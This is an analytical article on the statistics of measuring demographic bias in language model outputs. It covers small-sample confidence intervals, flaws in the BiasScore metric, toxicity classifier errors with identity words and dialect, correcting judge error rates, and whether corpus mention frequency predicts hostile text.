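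This instability also makes it hard to judge whether mitigation works. AdvPromptSet, another of the prompt sets, consists of sentences from Wikipedia and online discussions. It has 53,660 prompts labelled "female" and 15 labelled "other sexual orientation". Before mitigation, GPT2-XL's worst group in this set was Jewish people, with an interval from 23.4% to 25.7%. After the researchers added an instruction to avoid bias, the worst group was "other sexual orientation", with an interval from 0% to 46.7%. Esiobu and colleagues concluded that such instructions made results worse for the most marginalised groups on some of the tests, but this interval is too wide to show whether that happened here.

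The results for Mexicans are harder to attribute to chance. On the ToxiGen prompts, the worst of 14 groups was Mexican or Latino in 16 of the 17 cases, and random variation in the continuations is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. This makes it less likely that the high rate for Mexicans in *Llama 2*, which also came from ToxiGen, was due to chance alone.

But the choice of prompts could still have affected the results by chance. All the models continued the same 431 sentences, about 31 per group, so a few unusually provocative sentences about Mexicans could have raised the rate in every model. The confidence intervals don't allow for this, because Esiobu and colleagues resampled the models' responses rather than the prompts. One of their tests has only ten templates per group, yet its interval for "The gay person" in GPT2-XL runs from 31.4% to 38.1%. An interval that narrow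 requires nearly 800 responses, and it indicates only how the model continues those ten templates.

### Counting uncertainty as bias

Esiobu and colleagues' summary measure, BiasScore, is especially sensitive to the number of prompts. It counts every subgroup whose 95% interval extends above the background rate, and having fewer prompts generally widens that interval.

If the background rate is 10% and the observed rate of toxic continuations about a group is 5%, whether the group counts towards the BiasScore depends on the sample size. When 1 continuation in 20 is toxic, the bootstrap's upper limit is 15%, so the group counts. When 100 in 2,000 are toxic, the upper limit is only about 6%, so the group doesn't count.

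The table gives the approximate chance that a group will count, again with a background rate of 10%.

| True rate for the group | With 20 prompts | With 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 88% | 97% |
| 15% | 96% | almost 100% |

A small group for which the model is half as toxic as usual will therefore count towards the BiasScore nearly two times out of three. A group with no toxic continuations never counts, even if it has only 20 prompts, because every resample also has no toxic continuations, so the upper limit is zero.

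The middle row shows a more serious problem, which is that a model that was equally toxic about every group would have a BiasScore of around 90% or more, even though Esiobu and colleagues describe zero as the ideal score. The overall scores they report range from 58% to 83%. A score of 60% means that 40% of the subgroups were clearly below the background, which would be very unlikely if the model's rate were the same for all of them. The score can therefore fall because a model treats groups less equally.

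Small changes in the score can also come from very few groups. GPT-2's ToxiGen score improved after self-debiasing because of a single group, as the number of groups counted fell from ten to nine out of 14.

There is a reasonable case for putting the burden of proof on the developer. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests that companies auditing their own models might assume a model is unfair and look for evidence that it is fair. But this requires a tolerance, because no amount of data can show that two rates are exactly equal. If the rule allowed groups to be up to 2 percentage points above the background, a group with 2,000 prompts and an observed rate of 10% would pass, since its upper limit would be 11.3%. A group with 20 prompts and the same observed rate would still fail, but clearly because 20 prompts are too few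 to show that the model treats the group fairly.

### Rereading the results for combined identities

Sample sizes shrink quickly when researchers combine categories such as race and gender. Esiobu and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL responded to AdvPromptSet's toxic prompts with toxic text most often when the prompts were labelled "Asian", especially if they were also labelled "female". Its continuations were toxic for 58.6% of the toxic prompts labelled "Asian" and "female", and for 49.7% of those labelled "white" and "male".

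But the figure for "Asian" and "female" comes from only 29 prompts, 17 of which led to toxic continuations, so its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 74%. The figure for "white" and "male" comes from 1,105 prompts, and its interval of about 47% to 53% lies entirely inside the first.

For this situation, Briscoe and colleagues propose a test that calculates how unusual a group's score would be if its true rate were the same as a reference group's. If the true rate for the combination of "Asian" and "female" were 49.7%, there would be about a 22% chance that 17 or more of its 29 continuations would be toxic. That isn't surprising for a result picked from 19 combinations.

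For harmless prompts, by contrast, "Asian" and "female" had the lowest rate of the six combinations of race and gender, at 6.7% of 134 prompts, compared with 11.6% of 2,670 for "white" and "male". The reversal could reflect a real difference in how the model responds to toxic and harmless prompts, or it could be due to chance.

Esiobu and colleagues also describe a "significant increase in toxicity" for toxic prompts labelled both "transgender" and "homosexual". The rate was 63.6%, but it came from only 44 prompts, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 49% to 76%. The 54.8% rate for "male" and "heterosexual" is well within that interval. On harmless prompts, the rate for "transgender" and "homosexual" was 8.6%, in the middle of the range for the other combinations of gender and sexuality.

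The model may still treat these groups unequally, because the interval for "Asian" and "female" is also compatible with a true rate 20 points above the rate for "white" and "male".

### When more outputs make a group look worse

Some measures, such as expected maximum toxicity, distort scores against the group with *more* data. Researchers generate several continuations of each prompt, take the highest toxicity score, and average these maximums over all prompts. Each extra continuation can raise the highest score but never lower it.

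The chance of at least one toxic continuation behaves in the same way. If each continuation has an independent 10% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is

1 − 0.9^*k*

for *k* continuations. This is 41% for 5 continuations and 93% for 25. If researchers generated 25 continuations per prompt for a well-studied group and 5 for a neglected one, the well-studied group would look more than twice as badly treated.

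Even if every group has the same number of continuations, that number affects the gap between their scores. Consider two groups whose true rates of toxic continuations are 10% and 20%. With 5 continuations per prompt, the chances of at least one toxic continuation are 41% and 67%, a gap of 26 points. With 25 continuations, they are 93% and almost 100%, a gap of 7 points.

### Collecting enough prompts

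The simplest solution is to decide how many prompts are needed before running the test. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the total number needed to compare two groups. With no tolerance for unfairness, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d*, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*₁² / *p* + *σ*₂² / (1 − *p*)) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of prompts about the first group. For toxicity rates, each *σ*² is the group's true rate multiplied by one minus that rate. Researchers need about 1,370 prompts, or just over 680 per group, to distinguish a rate of 10% from 15%, but fewer than 200 per group to distinguish 10% from 20%. Esiobu and colleagues had 29 toxic prompts for the smaller group. They would have needed about 300 to detect a true difference as large as the one they observed between the "Asian" and "female" group and the "white" and "male" group.

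By the same formula, the best way to divide a fixed number of prompts is in proportion to the two values of *σ*, which means 46% and 54% for rates of 10% and 15%. The groups' shares of the population don't affect this split. A test with 20 prompts for one group and 2,000 for the other compares them no more precisely than a test with 40 for each.

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) uses a stricter method based on Bernstein's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to be far from the true average. The limit depends on the number of items, their variance and the largest value each can take. Unlike Singh and colleagues' formula, this method doesn't assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, a poor approximation for very small groups.

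"Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?" (Ethayarajh, 2020) gives the example of a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on those that don't. Establishing this bias with 95% confidence would take 11,903 sentences, about 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest test set for the purpose. With the 3,160 sentences in WinoBias, the difference would have to be at least 9.75 points to be established with the same confidence.

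These figures assume the largest possible variance. For two equally large groups with an average toxicity rate of 10%, the same formula requires only about 1,270 prompts to establish an observed difference of 5 points. The intervals are also wider than necessary. When Ethayarajh tested the method on samples as small as 100, his 95% intervals contained the true difference every time. Bernstein bounds guard against false accusations of bias, but they make real bias harder to establish.

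### Borrowing information from other groups

If more prompts aren't available, researchers can use partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the result for other groups. Small groups move further than large ones. Briscoe and colleagues' version, applied to a toxicity rate, is

adjusted rate = (toxic continuations + *λ* × rate for other groups) / (*n* + *λ*)

The constant *λ* sets how much weight the other groups get, and values of 5, 10 and 20 worked well in their experiments. For example, if 8 out of 10 continuations about a group are negative and the rate for other groups is 18.5%, then with *λ* = 10 the adjusted rate is about 49%. This is much lower than the raw rate of 80%, but still far above the rate for other groups.

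Briscoe and colleagues tested the method by drawing samples of 5 to 150 items from much larger groups in census and reoffending data. The adjusted scores were closer to the full groups' scores in every experiment.

However, pooling also shrinks real differences. Suppose a model's true toxicity rate is 30% for a group with 20 prompts and 10% for everyone else. With *λ* = 20, the group's adjusted rate will average 20%, which halves the gap. Pooling gives better estimates for typical small groups, but it does least well for a small group that the model treats unusually badly, which is often the group researchers most want to find.

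### Leaving small groups out

Many researchers exclude groups below a certain size, as Meta did with Hinduism and atheism in *Llama 2*. Esiobu and colleagues listed combinations of identities only if they had at least 20 toxic and 20 harmless prompts.

Excluding small groups prevents misleading figures. If the true toxicity rate were 10%, the standard error would be 8.7 percentage points for the 12 prompts about Hinduism and 5.6 points for the 29 about atheism. When Esiobu and colleagues kept atheism in their BOLD results, it was the worst group for one version of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, with an interval from 0% to 21.4%.

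If results leave out small groups, readers may assume those groups have no problem. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Setting a minimum group size doesn't guarantee clear results. Petersen and colleagues required at least 100 people per group in a study of young offenders, and still found it "near-impossible" to make reliable statements about fairness. They argue that broad representation matters at least as much in test data as in training data.

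Their preferred solution is to report a confidence interval for every group, so that readers can see the result and how little data it depends on. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the effective sample size for each subgroup.

Recent evaluations follow this advice unevenly. *RupeeBias* (2026), a test of economic guidance for people in India, gives intervals for each model and language. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average gap between answers to prompts that differed only in the person's demographic details was 8.1%, with an interval from 8.1% to 8.2%. A narrow interval around the average doesn't show how precise the result is for any one group.

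*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) tests whether small samples of survey respondents exaggerate the differences between subgroups. It reports a correlation of −0.007 between a subgroup's size and the lead of its most popular answer over the second, and treats this as evidence that noise isn't responsible for the differences. This is weak evidence, because the same lead is less reliable in a smaller group. A 10-point lead is fairly secure among 1,000 respondents, but among 20 it amounts to two people.

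*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) measures how well 12 models protect different demographic groups. For each model and group, it resamples the prompts to calculate an interval for the difference between the group's protection and the model's average. About 31% of the intervals in English and 33% in Portuguese include zero, so in roughly a third of cases it is uncertain whether the group is protected better or worse than average, if it differs at all. The paper also states that no group switched from better to worse than average, or the reverse, in any of the 1,000 resamples. These two claims contradict each other if the intervals are ordinary bootstrap intervals, which extend past zero only if some of the resamples do.

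## When the toxicity classifier produces the gap

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct scoring mistakes. A toxicity classifier that makes more mistakes about one group than another can produce a gap between them even when the language model treats both the same way.

Suppose a model's continuations are toxic 2% of the time for each of two groups, and the classifier catches every toxic one. It also flags some harmless text by mistake. The share of harmless text that it flags, called its false positive rate, is 1% for the first group and 6% for the second. The share of all continuations that it flags is

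measured rate = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*f*

where *θ* is the true toxicity rate, *s* is the share of toxic text that the classifier catches and *f* is the false positive rate. This gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, for the first group and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06, or about 8%, for the second. Three-quarters of the flagged continuations about the second group are harmless.

The classifier's errors distort the ratio between groups more as language models become less toxic. If mitigation cuts the true rate to 0.2% for both groups, the measured rates fall to about 1.2% and 6.2%, and the ratio between them rises from 2.6 to 5.2. A researcher would report substantial residual bias even though the true rates are equal.

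Classifier errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs about one group are toxic and 15% of its outputs about another are. If the classifier detects 90% of the toxic outputs about the first group and 60% of those about the second, with no false positives, both measured rates are 9%.

The classifier alone could explain the gap between Mexicans and Asians in *Llama 2* only if its false positive rates for the two groups differed by at least 14.6 points, assuming it caught the same share of the toxic text about each. That would be a large difference, though researchers have found differences nearly as large in other classifiers.

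### How identity words came to look toxic

The best-documented case is Perspective, a free service that Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled toxic or not toxic. The table shows how often some identity words appeared.

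| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

A comment containing "gay" was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that flagged every comment containing the word would be right more often than not.

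Mention frequency doesn't explain this pattern. "Gay" was nearly as common as "black" and about 17 times as common as "heterosexual", yet it had the highest ratio. The errors arose because "gay" appeared so often in abuse, and so rarely in ordinary conversation, that the classifier associated the word itself with toxicity.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a later account of the same problem, reports an audit which found that most training comments naming a race, religion or gender were toxic, and that raters had labelled them correctly. The pattern seems less uniform in the Wikipedia data, where, by the same estimate as for "gay", only about 19% of comments containing "muslim" and 11% of those containing "black" were toxic.

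As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. They assumed these passages were harmless, and when they checked 1,000 passages, 99.5% were. For each identity word, they added enough passages to make the toxic share of texts containing it match that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained other classifiers with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

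They then tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and added up the differences between each identity word's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total was 74.13 for the original classifiers, 77.72 with the random passages and 52.94 with the targeted ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

Here, representation in the training data does explain bias, although the bias is in the toxicity classifier. Harmless mentions of some groups were underrepresented. The control showed that simply adding more text didn't help. But because all the targeted passages were harmless, the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of content. About 71% of the original disparity also remained.

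Checking a classifier's performance on each group separately can miss this kind of bias. In a simulated example by Dixon and colleagues, a randomly chosen toxic comment scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time within each of three groups. When they combined the groups, the figure fell to 79%, because harmless comments about one group scored higher than many toxic comments about the others. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later introduced measures that compare groups' whole distributions of scores, so the result doesn't depend on where researchers set the cut-off for toxicity.

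### Dialect and the limits of automatic debiasing

Classifiers also tend to give higher toxicity scores to African American English. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective scored 27.9% of a sample of tweets in this dialect above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. Nobody had labelled the tweets for toxicity, so some of the difference could be real.

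Adding harmless examples is less promising here because the labels may be wrong. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied 86,000 tweets that raters had labelled without seeing who wrote them or what conversation they came from. Toxic labels had a correlation of 0.41 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. Earlier research found that raters label fewer tweets in this dialect as toxic when someone draws their attention to it.

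Zhou and colleagues tried two kinds of automatic debiasing. In the first, they trained the main classifier together with a simpler one that used only the estimated dialect, then discarded the simpler one. They intended this to make the main classifier rely on other features. In the second, they trained on only a third of the tweets. Of the selections they tried, tweets that were hard for a classifier to learn worked best for reducing dialect bias, since easy examples often contain a superficial clue to the label.

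They also tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3, an older language model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier scored the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the label. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that had been labeled toxic. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

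| Training method | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | All tweets by African American authors flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Joint training with a dialect-only classifier | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hard third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors reported their own race. Training on the hard tweets reduced false positives for the dialect but slightly increased the ratio between the two groups of authors, from 1.74 to 1.84. Correcting the labels reduced the ratio to 1.53. We can't tell from either measure how much bias remains, because comparing the groups requires assuming that both write toxic tweets equally often, and calculating false positive rates requires assuming that the dataset's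 original labels are correct.

Reducing a toxicity classifier's bias against one kind of word could worsen its bias against another. When Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to rely less on swear words, the false positive rate for tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%. But the rate rose from 10.2% to 14.0% for tweets that mentioned a minority identity inoffensively, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

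### When human readers disagree with the score

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text from language models before and after applying various methods of reducing toxic output. The methods ranked in much the same order by average human rating as by average Perspective score. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

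Identity words were common among the flagged texts. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from the original model and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For a model trained on heavily filtered text, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations scored above 0.5. One researcher read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which false positives make up a larger share of the flagged text as real toxicity falls.

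A gap between dialects also seemed to disappear when people rated toxicity. The original model generated 25 continuations of each tweet it was given as a prompt. Perspective counted at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the tweets in African American English and 59% of those in white-aligned English. The average human toxicity ratings were almost identical, at 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

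This is weaker evidence against the classifier than it first appears. The raters saw only 100 samples per dialect, and the standard errors were 0.04 and 0.02, so a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.10. The two measures also differ, because the rates of 72% and 59% are for at least one toxic continuation in 25. They would correspond to only 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations if continuations of the same prompt were independent. A hundred ratings per dialect can't reliably detect a difference that small, so they don't show that Perspective was wrong about the gap.

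Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Agreement between Welbl and colleagues' raters was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave the same comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. The raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about those identities. A group's toxicity rate, as measured by human ratings, therefore depends partly on who the raters are.

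### Correcting each group's rate

Once researchers have decided whose judgement to use, they can correct a classifier's results with a sample of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that rearranges the equation for the measured rate:

*θ* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the classic way to estimate how common something is when measurements contain errors. To use it for demographic groups, researchers would have people label some continuations about each group, then estimate *s* and *f* separately for each. In the example at the start, the corrected rate is (0.0298 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) for the first group and (0.0788 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) for the second. Both equal 2%, so the gap disappears.

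Using one set of error rates for both groups would not remove the gap. With the average false positive rate of 3.5%, the corrected rates would be −0.5% and 4.5%. The gap would be about 5.1 points, slightly larger than before the correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates the same problem in comparisons of language models rather than groups. Fiedler used other models to judge two models' answers to exam questions, and the judges' accuracy depended on whose answers they were judging. In biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. The resulting bias is inversely proportional to *s* − *f*, so it is largest when the judge can barely distinguish right from wrong answers.

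Even with separate error rates, the correction can require many labels. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 1,000 labelled harmless continuations about the second group would give its corrected rate a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, even with unlimited unlabelled continuations, which is large compared with a true rate of 2%. If researchers ignored the classifier and had people label 1,000 random continuations, the standard error would be only 0.4 points.

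Because the classifier in this example catches all toxic text, researchers could label fewer continuations by checking only those it flags. About a quarter of the flagged 7.9% would be toxic, giving a toxicity rate of about 2%. Labelling 100 of the flagged continuations would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A real classifier also misses some toxic text, so researchers would need to label a sample of the unflagged continuations as well.

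### Language models as judges

Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. After that, researchers won't be able to use it to rescore old outputs or measure its errors on new text. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without keeping earlier versions available. In one case described by Hartmann and colleagues, a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts in a standard set as toxic than an earlier version had. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that research on its behaviour can continue.

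Other classifiers may share its errors. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* reports consistent demographic disparities across datasets and scoring methods, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one tool is responsible. But this agreement is weaker evidence if the tools were trained on similar text or labels, because they could all make the same mistake.

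Researchers now often use general-purpose language models as judges instead. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on social media comments that human raters had scored for hatefulness. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. In a wider comparison of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do this less.

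Sachdeva and Boudol then estimated each judge's threshold for comments aimed at each of 14 groups, relative to that judge's usual threshold. Of the 126 combinations of judge and group, 82 differed significantly from what the human ratings predicted. All nine judges had a lower threshold for comments aimed at Muslims, so they called them hateful more readily, and most also had a lower threshold for comments aimed at Jewish people. The threshold was generally higher for comments aimed at gay people, the opposite of what one would expect if the judges had inherited the early classifiers' problem with the word "gay". For comments aimed at Black people, the threshold was generally higher among the more capable judges and lower among the less capable ones. Changing the judge could therefore change which group appears to be treated worst.

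These comments were about people targeted by possible hate speech, so the results don't show how often the judges flag harmless sentences that merely name a group. A judge's threshold also depended on details of the instructions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most models became less likely to give hateful ratings, though the change was significant for only four of the nine.

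The evidence about dialect is less direct. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that language models associated dialect speakers with stereotypical traits and showed similar bias when making decisions about them. The models were more biased when told that someone spoke a dialect than when given text written in it. The tests didn't involve scoring toxicity, but the results are a reason to check whether model judges score dialect text fairly before using those judges to compare groups.

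## Corpus counts: do rarely mentioned groups get worse scores?

Even a perfectly fair classifier could be used only to find which groups get worse text, not the cause. The most direct way to test whether representation explains the difference is to count each group's mentions in a corpus and compare the counts with what models write. Few researchers have measured both for the same groups. Their results suggest that mention frequency predicts fairly well whether a group appears in a model's stories and how much specific detail the model gives about it, but it predicts the text's hostility poorly.

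### Four corpora and four kinds of identity

Esiobu and colleagues counted demographic terms in English training text from Common Crawl and OpenWebText2 (both collections of web pages), Wikipedia, and the technology news site HackerNews. They took the terms from HolisticBias, the list they used for their HolisticBiasR prompts, and recorded the share of documents containing each term. Their averages mostly reflect Common Crawl, which supplied about 96% of the 665 million documents.

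Even for gender, the result depends on which words one counts. Documents with "he" pronouns outnumber those with "she" pronouns in all four corpora, by a factor of 1.8 in Common Crawl, 2.2 in OpenWebText2, 2.7 in Wikipedia and 3.8 in HackerNews. Yet on average "female" appears in 3.5% of documents and "male" in 2.7%. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers treat men as the default and tend to mention gender when someone is not a man.

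They then tested whether uneven counts are associated with bias. For each of four kinds of identity, they calculated the standard deviation of the terms' frequencies, which measures how unequally the corpora mention the groups. They compared this with bias scores from an earlier study of two chatbots, DialoGPT and BlenderBot 2.0, where higher scores mean more bias.

| Kind of identity | Bias in DialoGPT | Bias in BlenderBot 2.0 | Spread of term frequencies (percentage points) | Average term frequency |
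|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 2.61 | 7.47 | 0.55 | 0.14% |
| Race and ethnicity | 3.09 | 5.78 | 2.14 | 0.94% |
| Religion | 2.20 | 5.40 | 0.73 | 0.34% |
| Age | 2.31 | 4.28 | 2.54 | 0.82% |

Esiobu and colleagues found no strong relation between spread and bias. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.26 for DialoGPT and −0.73 for BlenderBot 2.0. The last column is consistent with the representation explanation in BlenderBot 2.0, where the kinds of identity with rarer terms tended to have more bias (a correlation of −0.67), but not in DialoGPT, where they tended to have less (0.43).

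None of these correlations means much. With four data points, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would put the four kinds of identity in exactly the same order on both measures, or exactly the reverse order, one time in 12, so even that result would be weak evidence.

The comparison has other weaknesses. As Esiobu and colleagues point out, the four corpora are not the ones used to train the two chatbots. The spread doesn't show whether a model treats the rarest groups worst or best. For age, much of the spread comes from "old", which appears in 14.5% of documents and often describes things other than people.

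*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), a more recent study, came close to a better-matched test. It compared BERT with models trained on only about 100 million words, and counted demographic terms in the small corpus and in a reconstruction of BERT's. Terms for Muslims made up 0.028% of the BERT corpus and 0.007% of the small one. If rarity causes bias, the models trained on the small corpus should score worse than BERT on Muslims in particular. The best small models matched BERT's bias score, but that score was averaged over all groups, so it doesn't show how the models did on any one group.

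### Where the common terms rank

Comparing individual terms would be a much better test than comparing four broad categories, because with 100 terms a correlation of 0.2 would be statistically significant. Esiobu and colleagues didn't run this test, and they give frequencies only for the ten most common terms in each category. However, for each of five models, they also list the five terms with the lowest rates of negative regard and the five with the highest. The table below counts how many of the 25 places at each end went to one of the ten most common terms. The counts come from their published tables, but they didn't do this analysis themselves.

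| Kind of identity | Common terms among the 25 best places | Common terms among the 25 worst places |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | 1 | 13 |
| Gender and sex | 8 | 2 |
| Religion | 9 | 1 |

For race, the pattern is the reverse of what the representation explanation predicts. "Black" appears in 7.8% of documents and was among the five worst terms for four of the five models. "White", the most common term at 8.7%, was the worst of all for OPT-175B, a large Meta model. "Alaska Native" and "Native Hawaiian" are outside the ten most common terms, but were among the five best for every model. The result for "Latino" is consistent with the representation explanation, because it was the worst term for two models and is also outside the top ten, appearing in no more than about 0.4% of documents.

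For gender and religion, the rarer terms did worse overall, but several of them, such as "effeminate" and "hermaphrodite", carry a judgement. "Satanist" and "Bahá'í" are both outside the ten most common religious terms, yet "Satanist" was the worst for all five models and "Bahá'í" was the best for four of them, so rarity can't explain both results.

The 25 places are not independent, because the same terms recur from model to model, and the four corpora only loosely match the models' training data. The table therefore can't show how strong any effect of frequency is. But the results differ in direction across three categories, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that rarer groups get worse text.

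### Words that name no group at all

HolisticBias also includes eight nonsense descriptions, such as "blicket" and "coodle", as a baseline. Some, including "doff", "fitch" and "tannin", are real English words, but none is an established name for a group of people. Prompts such as "The blicket grandmother worked as" give a rough idea of what a model writes about a group absent from its training data.

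Nonsense words do not appear to score worse than average, although they should score very badly if unfamiliarity produced hostility. For each of 17 combinations of model and settings, Esiobu and colleagues report an interval for the nonsense word with the highest rate of negative regard. In 16 cases, the interval includes the model's average rate over all descriptions of people, and in the other case it lies entirely below that average. For GPT2-XL, the worst word was "blicket", with an interval from 12.5% to 21.9%, and the average was 18.5%. Because each interval is for the worst of eight words, a typical nonsense word probably had a lower rate of negative regard than average.

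That average includes descriptions such as "an addict", so comparisons with particular groups are more informative. For OPT-1.3B, a smaller version of OPT-175B, the interval is 36% to 49% for "white" and 25% to 36% for the worst nonsense word. For the largest BLOOM model tested, the interval is 45% to 57.5% for "Satanist" and 12% to 22% for the worst nonsense word. In both comparisons, the model's output was more negative about a group in its training data than about one that doesn't exist.

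Averaged over the 17 cases, BiasScore counts 44% of the nonsense words as above the background rate, compared with 70% of all descriptions. This makes the contrast look larger than it is, because the score is more likely to flag descriptions with few prompts. The percentages for the nonsense words are consistent with about 320 responses each in most models, while some real descriptions seem to have had only about ten.

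When a prompt contains an unknown word, the model can still use the rest of the prompt, so it writes roughly what it would write about any grandmother. This fits the theoretical prediction that rarity alone leads to generic rather than hostile text. Unlike the blickets, a real minority is mentioned in the corpus, and those few mentions may be mostly hostile.

### What word counts miss

Many of the terms have other meanings. The counts for "white" and "black" include every document that mentions the colours, so both may be much less common as names for people than they appear. The same ambiguity affects the scores, because when a model uses a term in another sense, its output isn't really about the group. Esiobu and colleagues found that "ace", "pan" and "poly" drew less negative regard than longer terms ending in "-sexual", and noted that "pan" also means a cooking utensil.

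The Indigenous names that did well are mostly compounds, which are rarer than single words and probably appear more often in formal writing, such as official statistics, so their good scores may reflect that style of writing. The choice of name may also matter a lot. For BlenderBot 3, "Latine", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino", had the lowest rate of negative regard of all the racial and ethnic terms, and "Latino" had the highest. Both words refer to the same people, so how often a corpus mentions those people overall can't explain the difference.

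Combining all the terms for a broad group makes the results less dependent on any one name. For GPT2-XL, 11% to 13% of continuations about Indigenous people had negative regard, depending on whether the prompt named a man or a woman, compared with 13% to 14% for white people and 18% for Black people. For BlenderBot 3, the figures were 23% to 25% for Indigenous people, 27% to 28% for white people and 29% to 32% for Black people. The gaps are smaller than the rankings of single terms suggest, but Indigenous people, whose names are among the rarest, still scored slightly better than white people.

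Counts are especially misleading for majorities, because writers seldom mention that someone is white or straight. A corpus may contain a lot of text about white people that never uses the word "white", and the text that does use it may be unusually concerned with race. For this reason, *Marked Personas* (2023) compares a model's descriptions of a named group with its descriptions of people from an unmarked default group to find the words that distinguish them. It found more racial stereotypes in descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in those people wrote from the same prompts.

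In the AdvPromptSet results, "white" had the highest toxicity rate of the racial labels in 16 of the 17 cases. The models may have been continuing in the tone of the prompts, since a classifier judged 24% of those labelled "white" to be toxic, the highest share for any of the 24 identity labels. This makes the result weaker evidence against the idea that rarity causes bias than it seems.

Word frequency also directly affects some measures of bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* warns that perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, is sensitive to rare words and variant spellings. A sentence about a rarely mentioned group can have high perplexity just because the group's name is rare. The survey recommends publishing word frequencies alongside any such scores.

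### Rare first names and rare cultures

Counting first names avoids some of these problems, because a name identifies a person without making race the subject of the sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan counted names in public versions of the corpora behind four models. Names typical of women and of several minorities were rarer. In a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, the median name appeared 13,593 times for white men, 2,142 times for white women, 1,034 times for Black women and 679 times for Hispanic women.

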